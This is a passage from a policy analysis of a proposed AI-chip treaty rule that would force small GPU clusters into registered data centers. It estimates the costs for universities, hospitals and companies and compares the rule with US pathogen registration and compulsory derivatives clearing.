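Kempner is well funded by academic standards, but falling short of 1,000 is not unusual. The Texas A&M System describes its new machine, VISION, as the nation's fastest university supercomputer. It cost $45 million and sits in a data center on campus, but with 760 H200s it would be too small, measured by speed, to stay there. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, placed it 66th in June 2026, and Texas A&M (2026) notes that it ranks above machines at Harvard, Cambridge, Purdue and the University of Florida.

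The table compares these clusters with some larger academic and public machines. Most of the chip counts come from the State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026). The Nvidia GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100, so the table counts each GH200 as one H100. The last column treats each machine as if it were alone in its building.

| Machine | Chips | H100-equivalents by speed | Under MIRI's draft |
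|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaAI, University of Illinois | 608 GH200 | about 610 | moves |
| VISION, Texas A&M | 760 H200 | 760 | moves |
| Kempner Institute, Harvard | 1,144 mixed | about 950 | moves |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200 | about 5,450 | not stated |
| University of Texas at Austin, newest chips | over 4,000 Blackwell | about 9,000 | not stated |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | 23,536 GH200 | about 23,500 | normally stays |

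The University of Texas at Austin is the outlier among American universities, with more than 5,000 GPUs according to *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. That total includes more than 4,000 newly acquired chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The university's new Horizon supercomputer, a national facility, is in a commercial data center run by the colocation company Sabey, so even a university that can afford thousands of chips may choose not to house them itself.

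Many campuses will have to find another building for their next cluster whether or not a treaty exists, partly because of power. Goodman, a technology director at Marquette University, writes in *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026) that a rack of current AI chips can draw 60 to 100 kilowatts, while traditional academic data centers were built for racks drawing 5 to 15. Upgrading their power and cooling requires construction.

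University clusters are also a shrinking share of computing capacity. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 50 universities with national laboratories and industry, and estimates that capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. If those rates lasted three years, universities would have 1.6 times their starting capacity and industry 5.6 times. Moving every campus cluster would therefore barely change market concentration, and the effect would get smaller each year.

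Renting 950 H100s for 70% of the year at October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour would cost about $16 million a year. In fiscal 2024, median spending on computing research of all kinds at research-intensive US universities was $6.1 million in states that traditionally receive little federal research money and $14.9 million in other states (Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, 2026). Only a handful of universities could rent a replacement for a cluster like Kempner's out of their existing budgets.

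Universities also subsidize their own machines. MIT's research computing office, ORCD, rents H200s to the university's researchers for $1.00 an hour, which is probably below cost. Texas A&M paid $45 million for 760 chips, or about $59,000 each. Spread over five years at 70% use, that comes to $1.93 an hour before electricity or staff. A university could keep paying the subsidy after a move, but its researchers would be more exposed to budget cuts if they relied on rented cloud computing instead of a machine the university already owned.

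Mid-sized owners have the most to lose. A state university with 200 chips in a campus machine room and no shared center nearby would have to find a commercial host. Harvard and MIT already use a shared data center in Holyoke, and a small college with a few GPUs falls under the limit of 16.

### Universities without a cluster

Most researchers never use a cluster like Kempner's. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Renting four H100s for 70% of the year would cost about $67,000. Researchers who need more usually apply for time on public machines.

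The United States has two main programs. ACCESS, funded by the National Science Foundation, gives out time on shared supercomputers in tiers, from small requests approved quickly to large ones reviewed competitively. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is newer and more focused on AI. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

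Rich institutions account for most use of the national machines. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and received roughly three-quarters of the computing time. On average, each of them therefore got only about a fifth more time than a user elsewhere, so most of the gap comes from who becomes a user. Some of that gap is expected, because these universities employ many of the people who do such research. But applying takes staff, experience and free time, which Allen and Taufer argue are scarcest at the institutions that most need the help.

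The current ACCESS award ends in 2027. In September 2026 the foundation gave $35 million to set up an operations center for a permanent NAIRR, and the center's leaders are still working out its rules. The foundation also made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025 on roughly the same budget, so fewer researchers can count on a grant to pay for computing.

Europe has put more of its public money into very large machines. JUPITER has about 25 times Kempner's capacity, and Isambard-AI, Britain's public AI supercomputer, has almost six times. Researchers apply for time on these machines, as they do in the United States. The index also lists Gefion, a Danish machine with 1,528 H100s. The charitable Novo Nordisk Foundation owns 85% of the company that runs it, and a Danish state investment fund owns the rest. Public and charitable owners can evidently run facilities large enough to be practical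 to inspect.

Cloud companies also offer free computing time. According to Shu and colleagues, Google lets academic and nonprofit researchers use a pool of more than 1,000 TPUs if they share their findings, and in late 2024 Amazon announced a cluster of 40,000 of its Trainium chips for university labs and other researchers. Amazon's pool has far more chips than any university cluster, but Amazon decides who gets access and can end the program at any time.

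A consolidation rule would not directly bind a university without a cluster, but it could still reduce that university's access to computing. If universities whose clusters had to move gave them up and applied for time on public machines, more people would compete for the same hours. Some public machines would also have to move. DeltaAI, which serves researchers nationally, has only 608 chips and would be offline during the transfer. Governments could offset this by expanding the public programs before the deadline, but the poorest institutions would benefit only if they also got help with applying.

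### What moving would cost a hospital

Suppose a hospital group owns four servers with eight H100s each, in a room at its main site. It uses them to analyze scans and run a language model that drafts clinical notes. Its 32 chips are twice the treaty's limit and cost about $1 million at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give.

The servers draw up to 10 kilowatts each, or 40 kilowatts in all. The table compares the hospital's options over three years. It assumes that:

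- electricity costs 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, and cooling adds 40% at the hospital
- a colocation company charges $300 a month per kilowatt, including electricity
- a dedicated data line to the host costs $2,000 a month
- the move costs $50,000, and the hospital rents replacement chips for a month at $45,000
- the hospital uses the chips 70% of the time, and rents at $2.74 an hour
- used servers sell for half their original price.

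Prices for small colocation contracts vary widely, so the results are only a guide.

| Option | Cost per year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the servers on site, with no rule | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Secure the hospital's own server room at $3 million a year | $3.06 million | $9.2 million |
| Move to colocation | $168,000 | $600,000 |
| Move to colocation, with $300,000 a year in tenant's own compliance work | $468,000 | $1.5 million |
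| Sell the servers and rent | $538,000 | $1.1 million |

Colocation more than triples the hospital's cost, but a large organization can afford the extra $420,000 over three years, and colocation is still much cheaper than renting. If hosts handled nearly all the compliance work, most owners with busy machines would keep their chips.

The fourth row adds the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for a small cloud's own duties as a tenant, which makes selling the servers cheaper than keeping them. The break-even point is about $170,000 a year, perhaps the cost of one senior employee. A treaty could therefore let every owner keep its chips but require enough paperwork of tenants to push most small owners into renting.

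A host without competitors could add up to about the same $170,000 to its fee before the hospital sold its cluster, which would double the hospital's colocation bill. A hyperscaler that offered both hosting and rental would have little reason to keep hosting cheap, since it would earn more than three times as much from a customer who rented.

If the hospital's servers were busy less than about half the time, selling them and renting by the hour would cost less than colocation, even if colocation carried no tenant duties. Many owners with idle machines could save money by renting today, so they presumably own them for other reasons. If thousands of owners tried to sell theirs within the same 120 days, used servers would sell for much less than half price, unless governments bought them.

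Owners of newer chips would have a stronger reason to move their hardware instead of renting. A bank that bought four B200 servers at 2025 prices would have paid about $1.6 million. Renting the same chips at the November index price of $9.52 an hour would cost almost $1.9 million a year. The bank would choose colocation even if it had to hire two or three people to deal with inspectors.

### Data, equipment and possession

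Privacy and banking rules allow the move but add work. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, lets a hospital give patient records to an outside company that handles them on its behalf if a contract binds the company to protect them. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has a similar requirement. Since January 2025, European banks have also had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and, for important functions, a plan for leaving each supplier. Hospitals and banks that already use cloud services will have lawyers who know these rules, but those that keep their AI servers on site to avoid the rules would have to learn them.

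The rules for a shared cluster can be stricter than the law. Boston University's *Research Computing Services and the Shared Computing Cluster* bars data covered by HIPAA from the university's cluster at Holyoke, though it accepts some less sensitive medical data sets. The restriction applies to the cluster, not the building, so a hospital could put its own locked and encrypted servers in the same data center but could not simply join the university's cluster.

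Inspection raises a harder problem. Under MIRI's draft, staff of the Coalition Technical Body could inspect the data used in any training run above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues say that logging and other restrictions would prevent disclosure of health information, trade secrets and banking data. The hospital's 32 H100s could reach 10²² operations in less than four days, so training an ordinary model on patients' scans might open those scans to an international agency. The draft lets the agency exempt medical technology from the training limits but doesn't require it to, so a hospital would want the exemption in writing before moving its chips.

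A signal takes about a millisecond and a half to travel 90 miles through optical fiber and back, too short a delay for a doctor to notice. Moving large files is a bigger problem. Boston University's link to Holyoke carries 40 gigabits per second, enough to send 10 terabytes of scans in about half an hour. An ordinary 1-gigabit business line would take 22 hours. A microscope or gene sequencer that produces terabytes every day needs either a fast link or a computer next to it.

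Reliability also depends on the link. If a construction crew cuts the fiber, the hospital's software stops even though its chips still work. A hospital could guard against this by keeping a small machine on site. Two H100 servers, with 16 chips in total, fall within the limit, but MIRI's draft forbids owners to split a cluster to get below it. A hospital that had always owned two servers could therefore keep both, while one that owned four might have to move all of them. Allowing every owner to keep 16 H100-equivalents on site and move the rest would remove this inconsistency. It would add little work for inspectors, because anyone may already own that many without monitoring.

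The memory limit makes it harder than it looks to keep a cluster small enough to avoid being covered. Two servers of H200s are no faster than two of H100s, but they have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, well over the draft's limit of 1,280. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000 cards also exceed the limit, although together they are only about as fast as seven H100s. Designers and engineers use these cards in desktop workstations, so the draft, read literally, would treat an architecture firm with 14 such workstations in one office as the owner of a covered cluster. This is probably unintended, and the draft would leave the definition of an AI chip, among other points, to a detailed annex.

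Moving out also means giving up physical possession. At Holyoke, only a few people from each university have physical access to the machines. To replace a failed part, the hospital's technicians would have to arrange a visit or ask the host to do it. Under the draft, a broken chip would still count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its components without permission. Sending a faulty chip back for repair would probably count as a transfer and need the agency's approval.

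An organization that keeps servers in its own building can also keep using them during a dispute over fees or if a supplier goes bankrupt. If the servers were in another operator's data center, that operator could disable the organization's access cards during a dispute. The organization would still own its chips and could eventually get them back, but it might lose weeks of use.

### How many companies own such clusters

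There seems to be no public count of companies that own small clusters. The State of AI Report index lists only machines that their owners have disclosed, and these tend to be large. Air Street Press, which publishes the index, notes in *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) that national machines are easy to count, while private ones are harder to observe and are estimated.

Disclosed corporate clusters include Eli Lilly's 1,016 B300s in Indianapolis and Jane Street's 4,032 GB300s in a Texas facility that the trading firm owns. Roche has 2,176 Blackwell chips spread across its sites in the United States and Europe. If each chip counts for about as much as a B200, Lilly has roughly 2,300 H100-equivalents and Jane Street about 9,200. Both fall between 1,000 and 10,000, the range for which MIRI's draft has no clear rule. Roche has about 4,900 in total, but any of its sites with fewer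 than about 440 chips would fall below 1,000 H100-equivalents and have to move.

The ownership data allow a rough calculation for smaller clusters. Owners other than the largest companies hold about 3.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If 1% of that were in clusters the size of the hospital's, there would be about 1,000 such clusters, together holding less than 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity. A rule could force thousands of organizations to move without visibly changing the large companies' market share, so anyone judging its effects by market share alone would miss most of the people it affected.

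### Whether remote use is already normal

Scher and colleagues regard relocation as a mild burden because people already use computers remotely through the cloud. This is largely true for university researchers. The machines in Holyoke serve more than 20,000 researchers, students and teachers, according to MGHPCC, and hardly any of them have reason to go there. MIT professors have put 384 of their own GPUs into a shared cluster, where colleagues can use them whenever the owner's group does not. In Texas, Tarleton State, a smaller university in the A&M system, uses VISION for computing that its president says would be "difficult to build alone". Remote access has given these people more computing than they had before.

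Nothing would change for a company that already rents from a cloud provider. A company with its own servers and no sensitive data or attached equipment, such as a software firm, would pay more but could otherwise work as before.

The argument is weakest for owners who decided against the cloud for at least some of their work and kept machines nearby, such as a hospital with confidential scans, a laboratory whose microscope fills a disk every hour, or a factory whose robots must keep working when the network fails. Other users' satisfaction with remote computing doesn't mean these owners chose badly.

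Organizations that use their chips remotely may still care who controls the building. Jane Street's chips are in Texas and its headquarters are in New York, so most of its staff must already use them remotely, but the firm still chose to own the facility. The universities at Holyoke similarly built a data center together instead of renting space in someone else's. Their researchers would notice little difference if Amazon ran the building, but the universities would have to negotiate with Amazon whenever the contract came up for renewal.

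## Pathogen registration: what inspection did to university laboratories

American universities have been subject to one compulsory system of registration and inspection for more than twenty years. Any US laboratory that keeps a "select agent", one of several dozen pathogens and toxins on a government list, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. The list includes Ebola virus, ricin and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague.

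*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) traces the pathogen rules to 1996, when Congress acted after a member of the Aryan Nations, a white-supremacist group, illegally obtained plague bacteria from a culture collection. At first the rules covered only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 extended them to possession.

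Unlike FedRAMP, the program binds the laboratories themselves, and a laboratory that can't meet the standard must give up the pathogen. But a university can keep its pathogens on campus if it can secure the rooms. The case therefore shows the effects of registration and inspection without the duty to relocate that MIRI's draft would add.

### What a registered laboratory has to do

An applicant tells the program about its building, the agents it wants to keep, the people who will handle them and the work they will do in each room. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets a certificate and return afterward, sometimes unannounced. The laboratory typically has to renew its registration every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone with access, also every three years. The laboratory needs permission for each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. In 2024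 the program carried out 196 inspections, and 18 people were barred after FBI checks. At the end of that year 8,902 people had approval for access.

In 2012 the government set stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, which include anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that hold them need three physical barriers around the stored agent, an intrusion alarm, and guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes. The Diffusion Framework later set the same response time for data centers with alarms. Tier 1 laboratories must also keep assessing their staff's reliability and have a way for staff to report one another. About half of all registered institutions hold Tier 1 agents.

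Small amounts of toxin, such as less than one milligram of botulinum toxin, are exempt from registration. A weight limit suits toxins because they do not reproduce. Living pathogens have no such exemption because a few bacteria can become billions overnight.

The toxin limit applies to the total that one principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a research group, controls, so three groups in the same building can each keep just under a milligram. MIRI's draft would instead add up all the chips in a shared machine room. Counting chips by research group would spare many more university laboratories, but a building full of exempt servers could be networked to do the work of a large cluster.

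Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories have a separate exemption, because they may find a select agent in a sample without looking for it. They must report the finding within seven days, and then destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory or register themselves. Berger and colleagues found that some veterinary laboratories had stopped testing for diseases caused by select agents because of the paperwork, the liability and the risk of fines for mistakes, which suggests that an exemption with its own forms can still drive small parties away.

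### What compliance cost, and who could absorb it

There are no good figures for cost by laboratory size. Berger and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety officers, public health laboratories and companies, but warn that the answers illustrate the costs without showing how common they are.

Some costs grew with the number of people, such as vetting for Tier 1 work, which could cost over $2,000 per person. Others were closer to fixed, such as alarms and the staff several universities hired to handle the records. Maintaining the security equipment cost about as much as buying and installing it. If that is also true of data centers, an operator that budgets only for buying and installing the equipment would leave out about half its cost.

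A 2017 rule required laboratories to prove that their methods of killing a pathogen worked before treating a sample as harmless. The tests cost from about $100,000 for two of the less hazardous agents to several million dollars for many procedures. Universities paid for most physical security out of general funds, but these tests were paid for out of research grants.

The program's 2024 figures show how much staff size varies among registered institutions. They count people approved at two institutions once at each.

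| Type of institution | Registered | People with access | People per institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 3,517 | 43 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 | 15 |
| Commercial | 39 | 1,221 | 31 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 89 |
| Private nonprofit | 12 | 752 | 63 |

An alarm system of the same price would cost an average state or local laboratory about six times as much per person as a federal one. State laboratories complained most about physical security, along with veterinary laboratories, whose buildings are about 40 years old on average. Building layout also mattered. Many universities rearranged their rooms so that fewer people had access to Tier 1 agents. Public health laboratories with open, shared floors couldn't do that, and would have had to vet nearly all their staff. A campus machine room that mixes AI servers with ordinary ones could have the same problem.

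Laboratories with military funding spent little to comply with the 2012 rules because the Defense Department had already required similar security. Hyperscalers would probably have the same advantage under a chip rule.

Complying with the rules also took time. One researcher estimated that administration took 20 to 25% of his working hours. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Army virologist Lisa Hensley told Grant that she got into her institute's highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, she said, a newcomer needed six to nine months to get into even a laboratory one level below. The Army adds its own rules, so a university would not necessarily be as slow. But a university scientist on a three-year grant has less room for delay than a permanent Army employee.

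### Who left and who entered

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the number of registered institutions fell from 291 at the end of 2015 to 247 in 2019 and 226 in 2023, then rose to 230 in 2024, a net drop of 21% in nine years. Universities made up 36% of the total in 2024. Because each type of institution has kept roughly the same share throughout, about 105 universities were probably registered in 2015, compared with 82 in 2024.

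Registration therefore did not favor companies or federal laboratories over universities, at least by this count. State and local laboratories, which have the smallest staffs, also kept their share. Many of them have a public duty to test for these diseases, and some get federal emergency-preparedness money, so they may have stayed registered because they had to.

The net decline hides how few institutions joined. From 2015 to 2024, 105 institutions withdrew, 27 of them in 2015. That leaves 78 withdrawals after the end of 2015, when the count stood at 291. If nobody left in any other way, only about 17 can have joined in the next nine years:

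291 − 78 + 17 = 230

Seven of the 17 got approval in 2024, so about ten joined in the previous eight years. Six of the seven had applied before 2024, one of them in 2019. Another 2019 applicant gave up in 2024. Withdrawals have slowed, to three in 2024.

The reasons institutions gave for leaving don't show whether the rules drove them out. In 2015 and 2016 they mentioned a change of research focus, a transfer of the work to another institution, or a wish for less administration. All three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which would be true whether a laboratory had lost its grant or found the rules too expensive. Inspectors rarely shut anyone down, and in 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations.

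Better evidence comes from the SARS coronavirus, which the government put on the select-agent list in 2012. Many researchers then closed their SARS programs and moved to unlisted pathogens. One who had worked with a select agent before told Berger and colleagues that she switched mainly to avoid the paperwork. Several universities had hired few or no select-agent researchers in recent years but still recruited people to study tuberculosis, which needs a similar laboratory but no registration. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole decline to the cost of high-security laboratories or a general loss of interest in dangerous microbes.

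The annual counts also start too late to include all the losses. Many laboratories let their registrations lapse after the rules changed in 2005, and more gave theirs up after 2012, so the total effect is probably larger than the fall since 2015.

### Research before and after the laws

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used published papers to look for harm to research. They collected papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after the laws, left out review articles, and separated work that needed live, virulent microbes from work that didn't. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and compared the number of papers with US research funding.

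By most measures the field was healthier after 2002. It published more papers a year and attracted new authors faster. Networks of institutions that wrote papers together grew for both microbes. Dias and colleagues had expected research to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, but found that it had not. This finding is the most relevant to market concentration, but it predates the Tier 1 rules and the fall in registrations since 2015.

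Authors also left select-agent research at a higher rate than they left *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for the anthrax work that did not need live, virulent bacteria. Grant's article reported a decline for both microbes, which overstates the study's findings.

The most striking result was the fall in papers per dollar. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the averages, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

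| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unlisted microbe, also became more expensive, so the laws cannot have caused the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

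Even the smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the laws, because government funding for biodefense rose sharply in the same years. Suppose a field gets $10 million a year and publishes 170 papers. Funding rises to $60 million, the established groups still publish 170 papers, and the new ones, busy hiring people and fitting out laboratories, publish 10. The field now publishes three papers per million dollars instead of 17, even though regulation has had no effect. Some of the money may also have gone into developing vaccines and drugs, which costs a lot per paper. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase in funding, so it can serve as a control for general trends in science but not for the effect of the new money.

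Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match grants to particular papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, also concluded that the regulations alone could not account for the higher cost. Anthrax research lost far more efficiency than Ebola research under the same laws, which suggests that other factors contributed. Anthrax may have attracted more of the new money after the 2001 letters. Alternatively, the new rules may have changed less for Ebola work because it was already confined to a few very secure laboratories.

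The funding boom could also have hidden harm from the rules. The numbers of papers and authors increased because there was much more money, and without it the same rules might have reduced both. AI computing has a similar problem, because spending is growing so fast that small owners could do badly under a chip rule while the total number of chips and users kept rising.

The researchers' accounts suggest that at least part of the extra cost was real. Some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that their work took twice as long and that research money was paying for guards, cameras and walls. The laws very probably made research more expensive, but the fivefold figure for anthrax does not measure by how much.

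Later data show that laboratories shared fewer samples. According to Shelby, Cartagena and colleagues, the CDC approved 4,402 transfers between March 2003 and December 2013, or about 400 a year. It approved 337 in 2015 and 137 in 2024. Including the Agriculture Department's approvals, the total halved from 463 to 231 between 2015 and 2024, a much steeper fall than in the number of registered institutions. Laboratories need fewer samples when fewer people do this research, so the rules for transfers may not be the main cause.

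### Visitors and contract laboratories

The FBI determines who is barred from handling select agents, and each registered institution decides who else may work in its laboratories. Most institutions require visiting scientists to go through their own vetting, even if the visitors already have approval at home. Several cut back or ended their visitor programs because of the expense, according to Berger and colleagues. A researcher whose university had given up its registration therefore could not count on working in another institution's laboratory.

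Small and medium-sized firms that develop vaccines and drugs against these diseases usually pay contract research organizations, which run experiments for others, to do the tests with live agents. At least one large drug company has closed some of its own select-agent laboratories and now outsources the work. The contract laboratories cover their security costs through higher fees, which the government ultimately pays because it funds most of this drug development.

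Some registered laboratories sell a kind of access, although the customer buys a finished experiment and the customer's staff never handle the pathogen. The closest equivalent in computing is paying a cloud company to run a model, rather than housing one's own machines in its building. Berger and colleagues did not collect the contract laboratories' prices or market shares, so it is unclear whether any of them could exploit their customers. Those customers had government contracts that would cover a higher fee, whereas a university department would have to pay for the same experiment out of its grant.

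Public help went mostly to institutions the government already supported, as it paid directly or indirectly for security at its own laboratories and at the National Biocontainment Laboratories, which are large high-security research centers. Public health laboratories got a little help, while universities and veterinary laboratories had no federal grants for maintaining security equipment. Berger and colleagues suggest institutions that drop out could send their researchers to registered facilities. That would work only if vetting visitors became easier.

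### How far the comparison with chips holds

Microbiologists have to be in the room with the microbe, so a scientist whose university gave up its registration often had to drop the experiment or study a harmless relative of the pathogen. AI chips can be used remotely. The owner of a relocated cluster could log in and carry on, so the loss of research would probably be smaller than it was for pathogens.

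However, remote use also makes it easy to rent chips to strangers, so the absence of gatekeepers among pathogen laboratories is less reassuring. Visitors are mainly an expense and a safety risk to a university laboratory, while additional customers bring a cloud company revenue. Displaced chip owners could rent from cloud companies, which would have both the means and the motive to charge them for access.

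Pathogen laboratories could also stay where they were. The number of registered institutions fell by only about a fifth between 2015 and 2024, and those that stayed had absorbed the cost or found the money. Under MIRI's draft, the owner of a small cluster would not have that choice, so the draft would affect operators more abruptly, even if their research suffered less.

Finally, the program inspects only 230 institutions, whereas MIRI's draft would cover more than 30,000 AI clusters by the estimate given earlier. At the program's rate of 0.85 inspections per institution, the draft would require over 25,000 inspections a year, in addition to the continuous monitoring it calls for. Even with so few institutions, the program took until 2024 to approve one application from 2019. A microbiologist can work on an unlisted organism during such a wait, but AI chips that a company had already bought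 would lose most of their value.

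## Compulsory clearing: sending a financial market through a few registered firms

Pathogen laboratories could keep working on their own premises if they met the standard, but after the financial crisis of 2008, traders in many derivatives had to use clearing houses, registered firms that stand between the two sides of a trade. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of an asset. Banks had made these contracts privately with each other and with customers, so during the crisis nobody could tell how much a failing bank owed, or to whom. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses. The US Congress wrote this into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the first national mandates took effect in November 2012.

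Eleven jurisdictions had clearing mandates by 2018, covering over 95% of the market in privately traded interest-rate derivatives. The mandates generally applied to financial firms, starting with the largest, and many exempted small non-financial companies. Most small traders can reach a clearing house only through a bank, much as most small chip owners could comply with a consolidation rule only through a host.

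### How one trade is cleared

Suppose an insurance company and a bank sign an interest-rate swap, a contract to exchange interest payments on $100 million for ten years. The insurer receives a fixed 4% a year and pays the short-term market rate. Market rates then rise, and the contract becomes worth $3 million to the bank. If the insurer goes bankrupt, the bank loses that $3 million.

A clearing house would replace this contract with two, one with the insurer and one with the bank. If the insurer failed, the clearing house would still pay the bank. To afford this, it collects daily payments for losses that have already happened and a deposit, called initial margin, against losses that might occur before it can close out a failed trader's contracts. Its members also pay into a shared fund for anything the deposits don't cover. *Central Clearing Mandates and Market Power* (Patel, 2026), a Federal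 Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, estimates from past interest rates that the deposit on a swap of this size would be about $3.2 million.

The insurer usually can't join the clearing house directly. It may be too small to qualify, or its own rules may forbid it from sharing other members' losses. Instead, it becomes a client of a member, nearly always a large bank, which guarantees the insurer's debts to the clearing house and charges a fee.

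Clearing has become much more common. The Financial Stability Board's *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018), an evaluation by the international bodies that set financial standards, found that the cleared share of interest-rate derivatives rose from 24% in 2009 to 62% in 2017. Patel puts the 2009 figure at 40%, probably because a cleared trade becomes two contracts and his estimate counts both. The Financial Stability Board's correction for this turns 40% into 25%:

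(0.40 ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − 0.40 ÷ 2) = 0.25

Banks, their clients and the clearing houses all told the Financial Stability Board that the mandate was the main reason for the growth. But the largest traders had moved early. By mid-2015, a year before the European mandate began, German dealers in one common type of euro swap already sent 90% of their new trades with other dealers through clearing houses. They cleared only 20% of their new trades with clients at that point, but more than 70% by mid-2017. The mandate therefore mostly changed the behavior of smaller parties. A chip rule would probably do the same, because hyperscalers' data centers are already close to the standard.

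### A new clearing house entered, but the old one kept the market

Before the mandate, the London Clearing House (LCH) was the only clearing house for interest-rate swaps, and it served only dealer banks. The prospect of compulsory clearing led the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which already cleared futures, to start clearing swaps in 2010, while LCH opened its service to banks' clients.

CME at first gained more of the new client business, but LCH has dominated since 2016. By 2024 LCH had more than 80% of clients' dollar swaps, measured by the value of the contracts outstanding. A market that two firms split 80 to 20 has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 6,800.

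Patel attributes LCH's lead mainly to netting, the offsetting of opposite contracts. Suppose the bank that made the swap with the insurer protects itself by making the opposite swap with a second bank. If LCH clears both contracts, they cancel out, and the bank needs almost no deposit. If the insurer uses CME and the second bank uses LCH, the first bank has to deposit about $3.2 million at each, although it has no overall risk. The bank will therefore prefer customers who clear where most other traders do, and charge the others more.

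The extra charge for clearing a dollar swap at CME instead of LCH reached about 3.5 hundredths of a percentage point in mid-2018, or $35,000 a year on $100 million. For a ten-year swap, it was 0.85 hundredths, or $8,500 a year, at the end of March 2026. CME required a smaller deposit on each contract, but that did not make up for LCH's larger pool. Patel concludes that clearing may be a natural monopoly, a business that one large firm can run more cheaply than several competing ones.

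Competition also made deposits less conservative. LCH used to require enough to cover the worst loss in its historical sample. In 2011, CME began requiring enough to cover 99.7% of cases, and LCH later adopted the same percentage with a stricter measure of loss. In Patel's example, switching from covering the worst case to CME's method cuts the deposit from $4.1 million to $3.2 million. Both firms stayed above the 99% minimum that regulators require. Operators of registered chip facilities might similarly compete for tenants by checking them less carefully, so inspectors would need a minimum standard too.

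### Concentration among the banks in between

Small traders deal mostly with member firms, whose number has fallen. The Chicago Fed's *How Concentrated Is the Clearing Ecosystem* (2024) calculates a concentration index of 3,180 for US clearing houses at the end of 2023, based on the deposits they require. That figure combines clearing houses that handle quite different products and excludes foreign ones such as LCH. The index for US brokers that clear for clients was much lower but had risen since 2007.

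The newest figures on member firms come from *How concentrated are swap clearing brokers?*, an analysis by the financial data company Clarus. The table combines them with the earlier counts.

| Market | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearing brokers, all products | HHI by client funds | 622 (2007) | 891 (2023) |
| US clearing brokers, all products | number of firms | 190 (2005) | 63 (2023), 71 (March 2026) |
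| US brokers clearing swaps for clients | number of firms | 22 (2014) | 12 (early 2024), 24 (March 2026) |
| One large EU clearing house for interest-rate derivatives | share of client positions held by the top five members | 83% (2015) | 78% (2017) |

The number of brokers began falling years before the mandate, partly because of mergers in the older futures business. Swap clearing for clients barely existed before the crisis, so there is no earlier level of concentration to compare it with. The client business was concentrated almost from the beginning. In 2018 five bank-owned firms held over 80% of clients' deposits for interest-rate swaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

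Two of the nine banks that dominated US swap clearing have left that group, Deutsche Bank by the end of 2016 and Credit Suisse by the end of 2021. The remaining seven hold about 95% of clients' required deposits, roughly the share that nine held before. If the banks in each group were equal in size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would have risen from about 1,000 to about 1,290. The seven are unequal, but each has at least 9%, so the actual figure is between 1,290 and about 2,200. Credit Suisse had 15.1% of the market, and its clients seem to have gone mostly to Barclays, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America.

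The ten largest member firms at LCH's swap service handled 94.2% of its client transactions in December 2025, the highest year-end share in Clarus's data. Ten firms handled all client transactions at ICE Clear Credit, the main US clearing house for credit default swaps (insurance against a borrower's default).

New brokers have entered the US market recently, but they are small. Eleven of the 24 firms in March 2026 were not major dealer banks, and together they held $194 million of the $194 billion in required client deposits, or 0.1%. They include a cryptocurrency exchange and three companies that run prediction markets, which probably didn't enter to clear ten-year swaps for insurers. The largest is Marex, a broker not owned by a bank. IFR, a financial news service, reports that Marex's futures and options clearing business had grown about 13-fold in five years, to $13 billion in client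 assets. Marex had only $72 million in swaps.

### The mandate, capital rules and low interest rates

The mandate increased demand for clearing services, but the evidence on why so few banks supply them mostly concerns the banks' capital rules and the work of clearing. The Financial Stability Board did not say how much each possible cause contributed to this concentration.

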